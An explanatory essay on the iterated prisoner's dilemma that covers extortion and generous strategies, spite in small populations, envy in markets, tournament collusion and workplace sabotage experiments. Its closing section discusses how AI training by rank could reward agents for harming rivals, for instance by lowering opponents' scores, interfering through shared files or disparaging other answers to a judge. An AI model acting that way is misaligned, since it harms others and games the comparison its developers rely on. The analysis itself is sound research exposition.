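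In a 2012 discussion of the paper on the website Edge, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, who study the evolution of cooperation, wrote that if each of two players guarantees itself twice as much as the other, both get nothing. In the same discussion, Press suggested that two players who understand these strategies could use them to enforce a treaty. A zero-determinant strategy can also fix the opponent's average anywhere between 1 and 3 points, although no player can fix its own. Each player could therefore set the other's average at 3 and lower it for a time if the other broke the agreement.

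Tit-for-tat doesn't give in to extortion either. It forces the two players' average scores to be equal, and the extortioner's relation then holds only if both average 1. An extortioner who can adapt would earn more by lowering its multiple to 1 and cooperating. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, study strategies that also resist extortion and can lead to fairness and cooperation.

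### Being generous instead

A player can also use the same mathematics to fall behind on purpose. Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, introduced a generous zero-determinant strategy that compares both players' averages with the 3 points for mutual cooperation. If the opponent's average is below 3, the generous player's is twice as far below:

3 − player's average = 2 × (3 − opponent's average).

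Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out one set of probabilities that does this. The player always cooperates after the opponent cooperates. After the opponent defects, the player cooperates with probability 1/8 if it had cooperated itself and 1/4 if it had also defected.

Four strategies are enough to show how generosity can pay. The table gives each one's long-run average against the others and against a copy of itself, with a multiple of 2 for the extortion strategy:

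| | Against generous | Against tit-for-tat | Against extortion | Against always defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.78 | 2.11 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| **Extortion** | 2.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| **Always defect** | 1.89 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |

The generous strategy comes first even though it loses to both extortion and always defect. Extortion outscores it by 0.67 points per round, but the generous strategy still earns 0.67 more against extortion than tit-for-tat does. It keeps offering cooperation, and extortion cooperates in return often enough to make the offers worthwhile. Always defect never cooperates in return, so the generous strategy earns 0.22 points per round less against it than tit-for-tat does. If the field had more than three copies of always defect for every extortioner, tit-for-tat would finish ahead of the generous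 strategy.

### Match wins and points in larger tournaments

Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament of 19 strategies, according to the Axelrod software library's *Overview of past Tournaments*, and included both kinds of zero-determinant strategy. Shulman reports that always defect won the most matches and their extortion strategy, EXTORT-2, won the second most. But EXTORT-2 finished second from last in total points, and always defect finished last.

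The generous strategy won few matches but scored highly. It scored about one percentage point more than generous tit-for-tat, which plays tit-for-tat but forgives some defections. Generous tit-for-tat scored about five percentage points more than ordinary tit-for-tat.

This was a single tournament with a small field, and the paper does not make clear how all the strategies worked. In 2025, Knight and colleagues added its strategies to the field of Axelrod's second tournament. The top four were:

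| Strategy | Average points per round | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategy | 2.834 | 93% |
| Borufsen's program | 2.825 | 90% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.819 | 94% |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.812 | 89% |

The generous strategy's lead over tit-for-tat was only about 3 points in a match of 151 rounds. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered across the ranking, so forcing a linear relation between the scores was no advantage in itself. A strategy's success depended on which relation it enforced and which opponents it faced.

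In larger tournaments, too, the programs that won the most matches differed from those that scored the most points. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper and colleagues, 2017) reports a standard tournament in which always defect and a program called Aggravater won the most matches. The eleven programs with the highest median scores had all been trained to maximise their total points. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) describes a tournament of 204 strategies. The programs with the most match wins behaved like extortioners but often got stuck in mutual defection, while the top scorers did not extort each other.

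### Winning matches in an evolving population

Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze argued in 2013 that winning matches is not enough for a strategy to survive in an evolving population. As the strategy spreads, it meets copies of itself more often, so it also needs to score well against them.

Suppose a large population contains only unconditional cooperators and extortioners with a multiple of 3, and that strategies spread when they earn more than average. When an extortioner plays a cooperator, the extortioner averages 3.73 points and the cooperator 1.91. Two cooperators average 3 points each, and two extortioners average 1 each. While extortioners are rare, both types meet mostly cooperators, so extortioners average about 3.73 points and cooperators about 3, and extortion spreads at first.

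Once extortioners make up more than four ninths of the population, they earn less on average than the cooperators, although they still win every match against them. Extortion then stops spreading, but the population's average score has already fallen from 3 points per round to about 2.5. In a population of tit-for-tat players, extortion could not begin to spread, because the first extortioner would average 1 point per round while the others averaged almost 3.

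Adami and Hintze found that zero-determinant strategies evolve into less coercive ones. They suggested that extortioners could avoid this if they recognised each other, cooperated among themselves and exploited everyone else. But they expected this advantage to be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition.

Stewart and Plotkin's *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that generous strategies replace extortionate ones and come to dominate large populations. Murase and Baek note in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2021) that staying ahead of the opponent is worth more in small populations.

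### Partners and rivals

Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund proposed in 2015 to classify strategies by what they guarantee against any opponent. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a willing opponent and makes full cooperation that opponent's best reply. If an opponent's defections push the partner's average below 3, the opponent's average must fall below 3 too. A rival strategy never has a lower long-run average than its opponent.

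Without noise, some of the strategies discussed so far fall into these classes as follows:

| Strategy | Partner? | Rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | No | No |
| Tit-for-two-tats | No | No |
| Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategy | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Yes | Yes |
| Extortion | No | Yes |
| Always defect | No | Yes |

A forgiving strategy is not necessarily a partner. TESTER earned more against tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round than it would have by always cooperating. The generous strategy also forgives, but an opponent who always defects averages only 1.89 against it.

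Tit-for-tat is a partner because it cooperates fully with its own copy and no opponent can average more than 3 points a round against it. It is also a rival because its long-run average equals the opponent's. A rival can still lose individual matches by a few points.

### What noise does to two tit-for-tat players

Noise prevents tit-for-tat from being a partner. One accidental defection between two tit-for-tat players starts a series of alternating defections that continues until something, such as another mistake, interrupts it. That second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. If both players are defecting and one cooperates by mistake, the alternation starts again.

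Over a very long match, the two players spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection. They average 2.25 points per round, the same as two players who choose by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer slows the decline but doesn't raise this long-run average.

If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, two tit-for-tat players can expect to score about 492 points each over 200 rounds (about 2.46 per round), instead of the 600 they would score without errors. When Knight and colleagues ran the second tournament with this amount of noise, tit-for-tat fell from first place to around 28th of 63.

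Tit-for-tat still counts as a rival if mistakes are rare enough. Its average can fall below the opponent's, but the gap shrinks towards zero as the error rate does. Its loss when playing its own copy does not shrink like this, because both players average 2.25 in the long run at any small error rate.

Generous strategies recover much faster. If two players use the generous strategy above and one defects by mistake, the alternation has a 1/8 chance of ending in each following round. It lasts about eight rounds on average, including the mistake, and each player loses about 4 points. But this forgiveness also benefits an opponent who defects on purpose. Over 200 rounds, always defect would finish about 222 points ahead of the generous strategy, compared with 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat.

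### Friendly rivals

A player that wants to be both a partner and a rival under noise must forgive mistakes without letting the opponent profit from deliberate defections, even though the two look the same when they happen. Yohsuke Murase and Seung Ki Baek searched for strategies that do this, which they call friendly rivals, in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*. A friendly rival must return to full cooperation with its own copy after rare mistakes, and no opponent may get a higher long-run average payoff than it does.

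These two requirements are enough to make full cooperation a best reply. Two players can earn at most 6 points between them in a round, and the opponent can't average more than the friendly rival. The opponent therefore can't average more than 3, which is what it gets by cooperating.

Murase and Baek considered strategies that choose each move without randomness, based on the last few rounds. None of the strategies that use only the last round are friendly rivals. Of the 65,536 strategies that use the last two rounds, eight are friendly rivals. Of those that use the last three, about 7 trillion are, but that is still only one in 2.6 million.

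They singled out one that remembers three rounds because it is easy to describe. They named it CAPRI after its rules:

1. Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
3. Punish an opponent's defection once, then return to cooperation if the opponent accepts the punishment.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

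Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the other defects while the first cooperates, which evens the scores. Both then cooperate again. With tit-for-tat, the first player would treat the punishment as a new defection and retaliate.

A player who remembered only two rounds could not safely use the same recovery, because an opponent could repeat this sequence:

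| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| Player's move | C | C | D | C | C |

The opponent defects in round 2, accepts punishment in round 3 and defects again in round 4. A player that remembers only rounds 3 and 4 sees its own defection followed by the opponent's. It would see the same thing if it had defected by mistake and the opponent had punished it, so it accepts the punishment by cooperating in round 5. The opponent can start again in round 6 and gain 5 points on the player every four rounds. A player that also remembers round 2 can tell that the opponent defected first, and CAPRI defects in round 5.

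A program can keep a running score instead of a list of recent moves. The program described earlier, which defects when its score is behind and otherwise cooperates, is also a friendly rival when moves sometimes go wrong. The sequence in the table doesn't work against it, because the opponent's second defection puts it 5 points behind. The program needs to track only the difference between the scores, but that difference depends on every round so far.

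Friendly rivals need longer memories in games with more players. In a three-player public goods game, a player who sees another defect may be unable to tell whether the defector is punishing the third player or attacking. A friendly rival in an n-player game needs a memory of at least n rounds. Murase and Baek's 2021 n-player version of CAPRI uses the last 2n − 1 rounds, or five for three players.

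A friendly rival doesn't necessarily score high in a mixed field. Against an opponent that always defects, it still meets its guarantee but earns only about 1 point per round. CAPRI defects in every situation its first four rules don't cover, which makes it closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. Defecting by default protects it from exploitation but may end cooperation with an opponent that behaves in an unfamiliar way.

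### How people respond to extortion

Press and Dyson's argument assumes that the opponent tries to earn as many points as possible. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people do this. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The researchers did not tell them what kind of opponent they had or how many rounds there would be.

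| Program's strategy | Participants | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents |

On average, the extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, and the generous programs earned less than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 68 percent of rounds, compared with 34 percent for the extortionate ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 30 to 40 percent, which could be due to chance.

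Participants gave up money by cooperating less. In the strong extortion group, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a participant 1.1 cents per round and the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues see withholding cooperation as a form of punishment. More than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

The researchers acknowledge that participants may not have had enough time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, but point out that people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were equally complex and offered similar financial incentives. However, the generous programs always opened with cooperation and the extortionate ones with defection. People cooperated 81 percent of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22 percent otherwise, so a habit of copying the other side's last move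 could explain part of the difference.

A later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), tested extortion under more favorable conditions, with participants who played 500 rounds and knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned 2.94 points per round and generosity 2.26. After people had time to learn, they cooperated about equally with both, since there is less reason to refuse cooperation when a program will never offer better terms. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation, which is much closer to Press and Dyson's prediction.

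Extortion can also be profitable between people if one side has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) describes an experiment in which one member of each group could replace another member. Thirteen of the 29 participants with this power behaved as extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents per round, while the other 16 earned 22.1 cents and the extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents. Participants chose whether to extort, so the extortioners may have differed from the other 16 in other ways, but the threat of replacement gave partners a reason not to resist.

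In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) instead paid a bonus to the player who finished ahead of their partner. Partners sometimes defected to discipline an extortioner, but the extortioners held out and the partners tended to give in. This resistance lowered the extortioners' earnings so much that extortion paid only because of the bonus. Without the bonus, players used generous strategies.

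## When does selection favour hurting rivals over scoring well?

Becks and Milinski's bonus for finishing ahead made extortion worthwhile. Selection of any kind seems to reward finishing ahead too. An animal's traits spread if it leaves more offspring than others do, a firm survives by being more profitable than its competitors, and a developer who keeps the best of several AI agents discards the rest. When only relative score counts, whether lowering a rival's score works as well as raising one's own depends largely on how many others are competing and how many of them the harm reaches.

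### One mutant among many residents

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a population uses it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy can't spread. John Maynard Smith's original definition assumes an infinitely large population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations, where a single newcomer can noticeably lower everyone else's average score.

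Suppose that N players each play one match against every other. One player, the mutant, uses a new strategy, and the other N − 1, the residents, use the old one. When the mutant meets a resident, the mutant earns a points and the resident earns b. When two residents meet, each earns c.

The mutant averages a points per match. Each resident meets the mutant once and other residents N − 2 times. The mutant therefore beats the residents' average, and spreads, if

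a > [b + (N − 2)c]/(N − 1).

This is the same as

(c − b)/(N − 1) > c − a.

The right side is what the mutant gives up per match by not playing like a resident. The left side is the harm it does to each resident, divided by N − 1 because the mutant takes this loss in all N − 1 of its matches, while each resident is harmed in only one. Selection in such a population therefore favours players who act as if they had an envy weight of 1/(N − 1), which is also the weight of an opponent's points in a round robin.

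For example, suppose the residents play tit-for-tat, the mutant always defects, and each match lasts three rounds. The mutant earns 7 points from each match and the resident 2, while two residents earn 9 each. The mutant gives up 2 points per match and lowers each resident's score by 7, so it spreads if 7/(N − 1) is more than 2.

| Players in the population | Mutant's total | Each resident's total |
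|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 |
| 4 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 | 28 | 29 |
| 10 | 63 | 74 |

In a population of up to four players, the mutant comes out ahead even though it would have earned more points by playing tit-for-tat. This is spite, because the mutant gives up some of its own points to lower another player's score. With five or more players, the same behaviour puts it behind.

In the population of four, defection then takes over completely. With two defectors, each defector earns 17 points and each tit-for-tat player earns 13. With three, each defector earns 13 and the last tit-for-tat player earns 6. Selection favours the higher scorers at every step, but everyone's score falls from 27 before the first defector appears to 9 at the end.

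A population of five can keep out one defector but not two, because two defectors would each earn 24 points while each resident earned 22. For this reason, Schaffer analyses stability as well as equilibrium. In a very large population, defectors would have to make up about two thirds of the players to outscore the residents.

Spite helps a mutant less in longer matches, because the mutant's own losses grow. If matches last five rounds or more, a player who always defects gets ahead only in a population of two.

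Other mutants may do better than always defect. If everyone knows that the third round is the last, a mutant that defects only in that round earns 11 points against tit-for-tat, which earns 6. This mutant spreads in a population of any size because it scores well, and the harm to its opponents is a by-product.

When the length of a match is uncertain, the earlier calculation for envious players covers every possible mutant. Setting α to 1/(N − 1) gives the same threshold as for N states that care only about relative payoff. No single mutant can get ahead of tit-for-tat if w is at least (2N + 1)/(3N − 1). To meet this threshold, matches must average at least eight rounds in a population of three and about five rounds in a population of five.

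### Hamilton on outscoring and spite

The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton noticed the difference between scoring well and outscoring others in a 1967 paper on sex ratios. He considered parasites whose young mate with each other inside the host before the daughters leave. A mother in such a species needs few sons, because her sons mostly compete with each other for mates.

Suppose two mothers share a host and each have 100 young. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with.

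| Sons of each mother | First mother's score | Second mother's score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 and 25 | 133 | 117 |

If the first mother has 50 sons instead of 25, she loses 17 points and the second mother loses 33. This is a mistake if she is competing with mothers in thousands of other hosts, and 25 sons is the best reply to a mother who also has 25. If she only has to outscore the other mother in her host, 50 is the safe choice, since no other number can beat it. Hamilton pointed out that players who wanted to outscore each other would choose a higher proportion of sons. He also warned against calling an unbeatable strategy optimal without qualification, because it may be the best reply only to itself.

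Hamilton's work on kin selection also leads to this condition for spite. His theory weights an effect on another individual by how closely related that individual is to the actor, compared with the population average. If an individual's relatedness to itself is 1, the average over the whole population, itself included, is 0, and it is equally related to the other N − 1 members, then its relatedness to each of them is −1/(N − 1). Harming them therefore counts slightly in its favour, with the same weight as before.

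In larger populations, selection favours spite only when it targets particular rivals rather than random ones. The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs inside moth eggs. Each wasp egg divides into many genetically identical embryos, which develop inside the caterpillar that hatches. Some of the larvae develop early, never become adults, and attack less closely related larvae in the same caterpillar. The attackers leave no offspring, but their identical siblings get more food. Selection favours the harm because it helps these relatives, which makes it hard to separate from altruism.

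### Small populations and close neighbours

Whether extortion succeeds also depends on population size. An extortioner with a multiple of 2 outscores Stewart and Plotkin's generous strategy by 2.33 points per round to 1.67, but two generous players average 3 each against one another, and two extortioners average only 1. In a population of two, the extortioner therefore scores higher. In a population of three, a single mutant of either type ties with residents of the other. In populations of four or more, a single generous mutant outscores the resident extortioners, and a single extortionate mutant scores less than the generous residents.

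*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) found a similar pattern in simulated evolution. Extortioners persisted in very small populations. In larger ones they could help cooperation get started, but they did not last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise found that cooperation was most common in large populations, where average payoffs came close to the best the players could achieve together.

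The N in these calculations is the number of players competing for the same places, which can be much smaller than the whole population. Suppose a large population is divided into groups of four who play only within their group. In a group with one defector, the defector earns 21 points and the others earn 20. In groups where everyone plays tit-for-tat, each player earns 27. If each group fills its own places in the next generation, defection spreads in the group with the defector. If all groups compete for the same places, the defector ranks near the bottom and tends to disappear, even though the players' behaviour and scores are the same in both cases.

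*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small groups of neighbouring countries, each of which can accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. In the model, countries with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept if they cared only about their own payoff. The model assumes that success relative to a few neighbours shapes a country's preferences, so the result applies to real countries only if that is true of them.

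Playing only with neighbours does not by itself make extortion stable. In simulations by Szolnoki and Perc (2014), when players copied better-scoring neighbours, the outcomes matched those known from populations without neighbourhoods, where extortion is not evolutionarily stable. This may be because a player's neighbours also earn points from others further away, so damaging them in one match has a limited effect on their scores.

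### Harm that reaches every rival

In a round robin, a player has to harm its opponents one at a time. A firm that increases its output lowers the price for all its competitors at once, so adding competitors does not dilute the harm in the same way.

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If each maximizes its own profit, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one raises its output to 6 and the other stays at 4, the price falls from 4 to 2. The first firm then earns 12 and the second 8, so the first has given up 4 to reduce its rival's profit by 8.

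All firms in this market get the same price, so the one that sells most earns most, however many firms there are. Duersch and colleagues cite Fernando Vega-Redondo's result that firms that copy whichever firm earned most, and occasionally make mistakes, reach the competitive output in the long run. In this example, the price falls to zero and no firm makes a profit, because each firm that gets ahead does so by producing more and the others copy it.

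### When rivals adapt to envy

In the cases so far, a spiteful player has always lowered its own score. But if its rivals know what it wants and adapt, it can earn more than it would without envy.

In the market with two firms, a firm that cares only about its lead over the other does best by producing 6 units, whatever the other does. A rival that wants profit and expects this will produce 3:

| What the firms want | Outputs | Price | Profits |
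|---|---|---|---|
| Both want profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The first wants a lead, the second wants profit | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both want a lead | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The envious firm earns 18 instead of 16, even though profit is not its aim. It gains because the other firm gives way.

Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, study how general this is. In their model, some players care only about their own payoff, while envious players also care about how theirs compares with the average. The envious players earn more than the others in broad classes of games, including many models of markets, arms races and public goods. Hehenkamp, in *The strategic advantage of negatively interdependent preferences in action-monotonic games*, shows that the advantage also exists outside those classes.

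Koçkesen and colleagues also show that an owner who wants only profit can gain by hiring a manager whose pay depends partly on relative profit, but only if the rival firm believes the manager will follow those incentives. In the example, once the rival has cut its output to 3 units, the owner could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 units instead of 6. A rival that suspects the owner has secretly told the manager to do this has no reason to cut its output so far. They acknowledge the objection that outsiders may not be able to observe such contracts.

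Most of their theorems compare envious players with others in the same game, not with what the same players would have earned without envy, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose two firms sell similar products and choose prices instead of quantities, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other's price). If both want profit, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one cares only about out-earning the other, it charges 3 and the other lowers its price to 3.75. The envious firm then earns 29.25, which is more than the other firm's profit of about 28.1 but less than the 32 it would have earned without envy. Selection between the two firms would favour it, but an owner who wants profit would not choose to be envious.

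Envy does not always put a player ahead either. In one of Koçkesen and colleagues' examples, two players can each yield or fight. Both get 10 points if they yield and 1 if they fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 15 and the other gets 5. Under the envy formula used earlier, a player with an α below 2/7 still prefers to yield to an opponent who is sure to fight, and so may end up with 5 points to the opponent's 15. A player with a higher α fights whatever the opponent does, and an opponent who knows this and cares only about points will yield. If both players have a higher α, they both fight and get 1 point each.

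In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains nothing from being known to care only about its lead, because the opponent expects constant defection and defects too. Extortion works better as a commitment because it rewards the opponent for cooperating. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion did particularly well when two separate populations evolved against each other, and that it benefited the one that evolved more slowly. A slowly changing population is like a player who has committed to a strategy, because the other side does most of the adapting.

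Envy can survive even in a large population if rivals adapt to it. Suppose some firms want profit and others, the envious ones, want to earn more than their rival. They meet in random pairs, earn the profits in the table above, and can recognise each other's type. While envious firms are rare, they spread because they earn 18 from most of their meetings, whereas profit-seeking firms earn 16 from most of theirs. But envious firms earn nothing from each other, so they stop spreading when they reach 2/11 of the population. By then, average profit has fallen from 16 to about 14.7. A large population therefore protects against spite when the other players don't change their behaviour, but not necessarily when they give way to players they know are envious.

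### A prize for first place: the Southampton team

When only first place counts, an entrant with several programs loses nothing by sacrificing all but one. In 2004, Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham organised the noisy, 223-program anniversary version of Axelrod's tournament described earlier. He allowed multiple entries, and a team from the University of Southampton entered programs that worked together.

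The programs had no way to communicate except through their moves. As Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, explain, each one opened with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection that served as a code. What an ordinary team member did next depended on the opponent's code:

- With another ordinary member, it cooperated.
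- With the team's leader, it cooperated while the leader defected, giving the leader 5 points per round.
- With anyone else, it defected for the rest of the match.

Noise could garble the code, so the team used error-correcting codes, which engineers use to send messages over unreliable connections. Members also checked that an opponent kept behaving like a teammate after giving the right code, in case an outsider had produced it by accident.

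The best of the team's leaders outscored the runner-up from outside the team by 13 percent. The University of Southampton (2004) quoted team member Nick Jennings as saying that their solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". But when the winning leader met an outsider, it cooperated for two rounds after the code and then played tit-for-tat. It finished ahead of other tit-for-tat players because its teammates gave it points and withheld them from everyone else.

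Rogers and colleagues measured the effect in experiments with 18 other programs. Every move had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong.

| Team size | Leader's average points per round | Best outsider's average | Tournaments in which the team came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.35 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.43 | 2.30 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.57 | 2.22 | 96% |

A larger team raised the leader's score and lowered the best outsider's. A single program would have gained little from spite in such a large field, but here the ordinary members lost points and the leader benefited. Rogers and colleagues compare this to kin selection.

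*New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) reports that the team took the top three places, but many of its other programs finished at the bottom. Grossman counts 60 programs, whereas the team's own paper describes four teams of 28, which would be about half the field. Jennings told her that around 20 would have been enough to win. *Iterated PD* (Bertram, 2004) notes that the team also damaged the scores of rivals willing to cooperate. In a comment on Bertram's post, the economist John Quiggin questioned in what sense the team had won. The team clearly won by the score of its best program, but ranking entrants by the average score of their programs would have given it much less reason to sacrifice any of them.

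The rules didn't forbid the approach, and Kendall doubted that anyone could prevent collusion. When the organisers repeated the tournament in 2005, they limited each institution to 20 programs, but by then many other entrants had formed teams. In the part without noise, leaders from different teams took three of the top four places. Southampton won the part with noise by 5 percent.

Eliminating low scorers should remove the programs that sacrifice themselves, and other researchers had found this moderately effective in tournaments without noise. But when Rogers and colleagues ran repeated noisy tournaments and removed the program with the lowest total after each one, teams of three or more won every time. Their ordinary members kept cooperating with each other after mistakes that disrupted cooperation between outsiders, so they were not low scorers.

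### Paying people by rank

Employers also reward rank when they promote the best performer in a group. An employee can then get ahead by working harder or by making colleagues look worse. Sabotage is hard to observe in real workplaces, so *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) studied it in a laboratory experiment with 336 students.

In the main version, groups of four played 30 rounds. One participant acted as the employer and chose whether to pay the other three the same wage or pay the one with the highest output more than the other two. Each worker then chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Effort and sabotage both cost the worker money. Luck also affected output.

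One unit of sabotage took one unit from each colleague, so it improved a worker's chance of finishing first as much as one unit of effort did, although it reduced the group's total output by 2 units instead of raising it by 1. Selfish workers had reason to prefer effort only because Harbring and Irlenbusch had made sabotage more expensive. In theory, effort and sabotage should both rise in proportion to the gap between the winner's and the losers' pay. At the largest gap, 192 units of the experiment's currency, each worker should choose 56 units of effort and 16 of sabotage, so sabotage would destroy 32 of every 56 units produced.

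The participants responded in the predicted direction, but less strongly:

| Averages per worker | Equal pay | Higher pay for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage of each colleague | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output | 13.6 | 16.0 |

Paying by rank raised effort by 13 units, but the additional sabotage destroyed more than 10 of them. The employers chose the pay schemes themselves, so groups with different schemes may also have differed in other ways. However, sabotage also rose with the pay gap in an analysis that controlled for total wages and the round.

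Workers with equal pay still paid for some sabotage, though they had nothing to gain from it. This could be spite in the strict sense, but it could also be boredom or confusion. The contest for higher pay therefore accounts for only about half of the sabotage that took place when workers competed for it.

Higher total wages led workers to put in more effort but not to sabotage less. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that the workers wanted to return a generous employer's favour, and that effort let them do so while improving their own chances of winning. Less sabotage would also have helped the employer, but it would have lowered those chances.

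In another version of the experiment, the instructions described the participants as employer and employees and called the harmful activity "sabotage" instead of using neutral terms. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units. Since the instructions changed both the setting and the word, the result does not show which change mattered.

Letting the employer and workers send each other messages had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4 units and average output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. Employers in these groups chose equal pay 60 percent of the time, against 29 percent in groups without communication. Many groups settled on high, equal wages in return for high effort, which removed the prize for finishing ahead. In the last round, when there was no further cooperation to protect, communication no longer made a detectable difference to effort or sabotage.

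## What happens to AI agents trained or selected for beating others?

The workers in the sabotage experiment could get ahead by destroying their colleagues' output. AI developers also compare agents with each other when they reinforce the better answers out of several, keep the best of several versions, or rank models on leaderboards. These comparisons reward harming a rival only if an agent can lower its rivals' scores.

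### Which comparisons reward harm?

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores an agent's behavior with a number called the reward and adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the simplest reward is the agent's own points. An opponent's loss then earns the agent no reward unless it also brings the agent points.

In zero-sum self-play, an agent plays against a copy of itself, often an earlier version. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The developer uses these rewards to adjust the agent, and the new version plays the next match. This suits chess and Go, where one player can win only if the other loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reward would be 1 for winning either 602 to 597 or 204 to 199, but 0 for drawing at 600 points each. The agent can therefore earn the reward for winning by pushing down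 its opponent's score. Self-play can instead reward each copy for its own points, so that neither benefits from the other's loss.

Selection by Elo rating works in a similar way. The system comes from chess, and it predicts that a player with rating θᵢ beats a player with rating θⱼ with probability

1/(1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)).

Under the Elo system, a player has a 50 percent chance of beating an opponent with the same rating and about a 91 percent chance with a 400-point lead. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that these ratings come directly from head-to-head results and take no account of the task. Points in the prisoner's dilemma would therefore matter only for deciding who won each match. An Elo ranking of Axelrod's first tournament would put Feld's and Joss's programs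 at the top and tit-for-tat near the bottom.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers to the same question, also uses Elo ratings to rank the models. Neither model can change the other's answer, so a model can win only by writing an answer that people prefer. Win rates and Elo ratings therefore reward harming a rival when agents play a game against each other, but normally not when a judge compares work they did separately.

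Group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores a language model's attempts against one another without rewarding any attempt for harming the others. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each receives a reward. The developer subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Because the attempts run separately, none can reduce another's reward, so an attempt can improve its standing only by earning more.

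Everything depends on who is in the group. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a five-round match against tit-for-tat. The table shows each attempt's result before the division by the spread. In the last column, the group consists of the two players in the match instead of the three attempts:

| What the model does | Points | Compared with the three attempts' average | Compared with the two players' average |
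|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in all five rounds | 15 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Defects in the last round only | 17 | +3.3 | +2.5 |
| Defects in all five rounds | 9 | −4.7 | +2.5 |

Constant defection earned the fewest points of the three attempts, so comparing the attempts discourages it. Comparing the two players instead encourages constant defection and a single late defection equally, because each number in that column is half the model's lead. A developer who trains several agents in one shared game could switch from the first comparison to the second without noticing, by averaging over everyone in the game.

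Separate attempts can also interfere with each other if they share files or other resources. If a judge reads several answers side by side, an answer that disparages the others may lead the judge to rate them lower.

### Strategies trained for points

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the 2017 study mentioned earlier, shows how selection by rank works when competitors cannot hurt each other. In Harper and colleagues' usual procedure, 40 versions of a strategy each played a large library of opponents. The ten with the best scores survived, and altered and recombined copies of them filled the other places. This went on for up to 500 generations. The 40 versions did not play each other, so a version could survive only by earning more points from the library than its competitors did.

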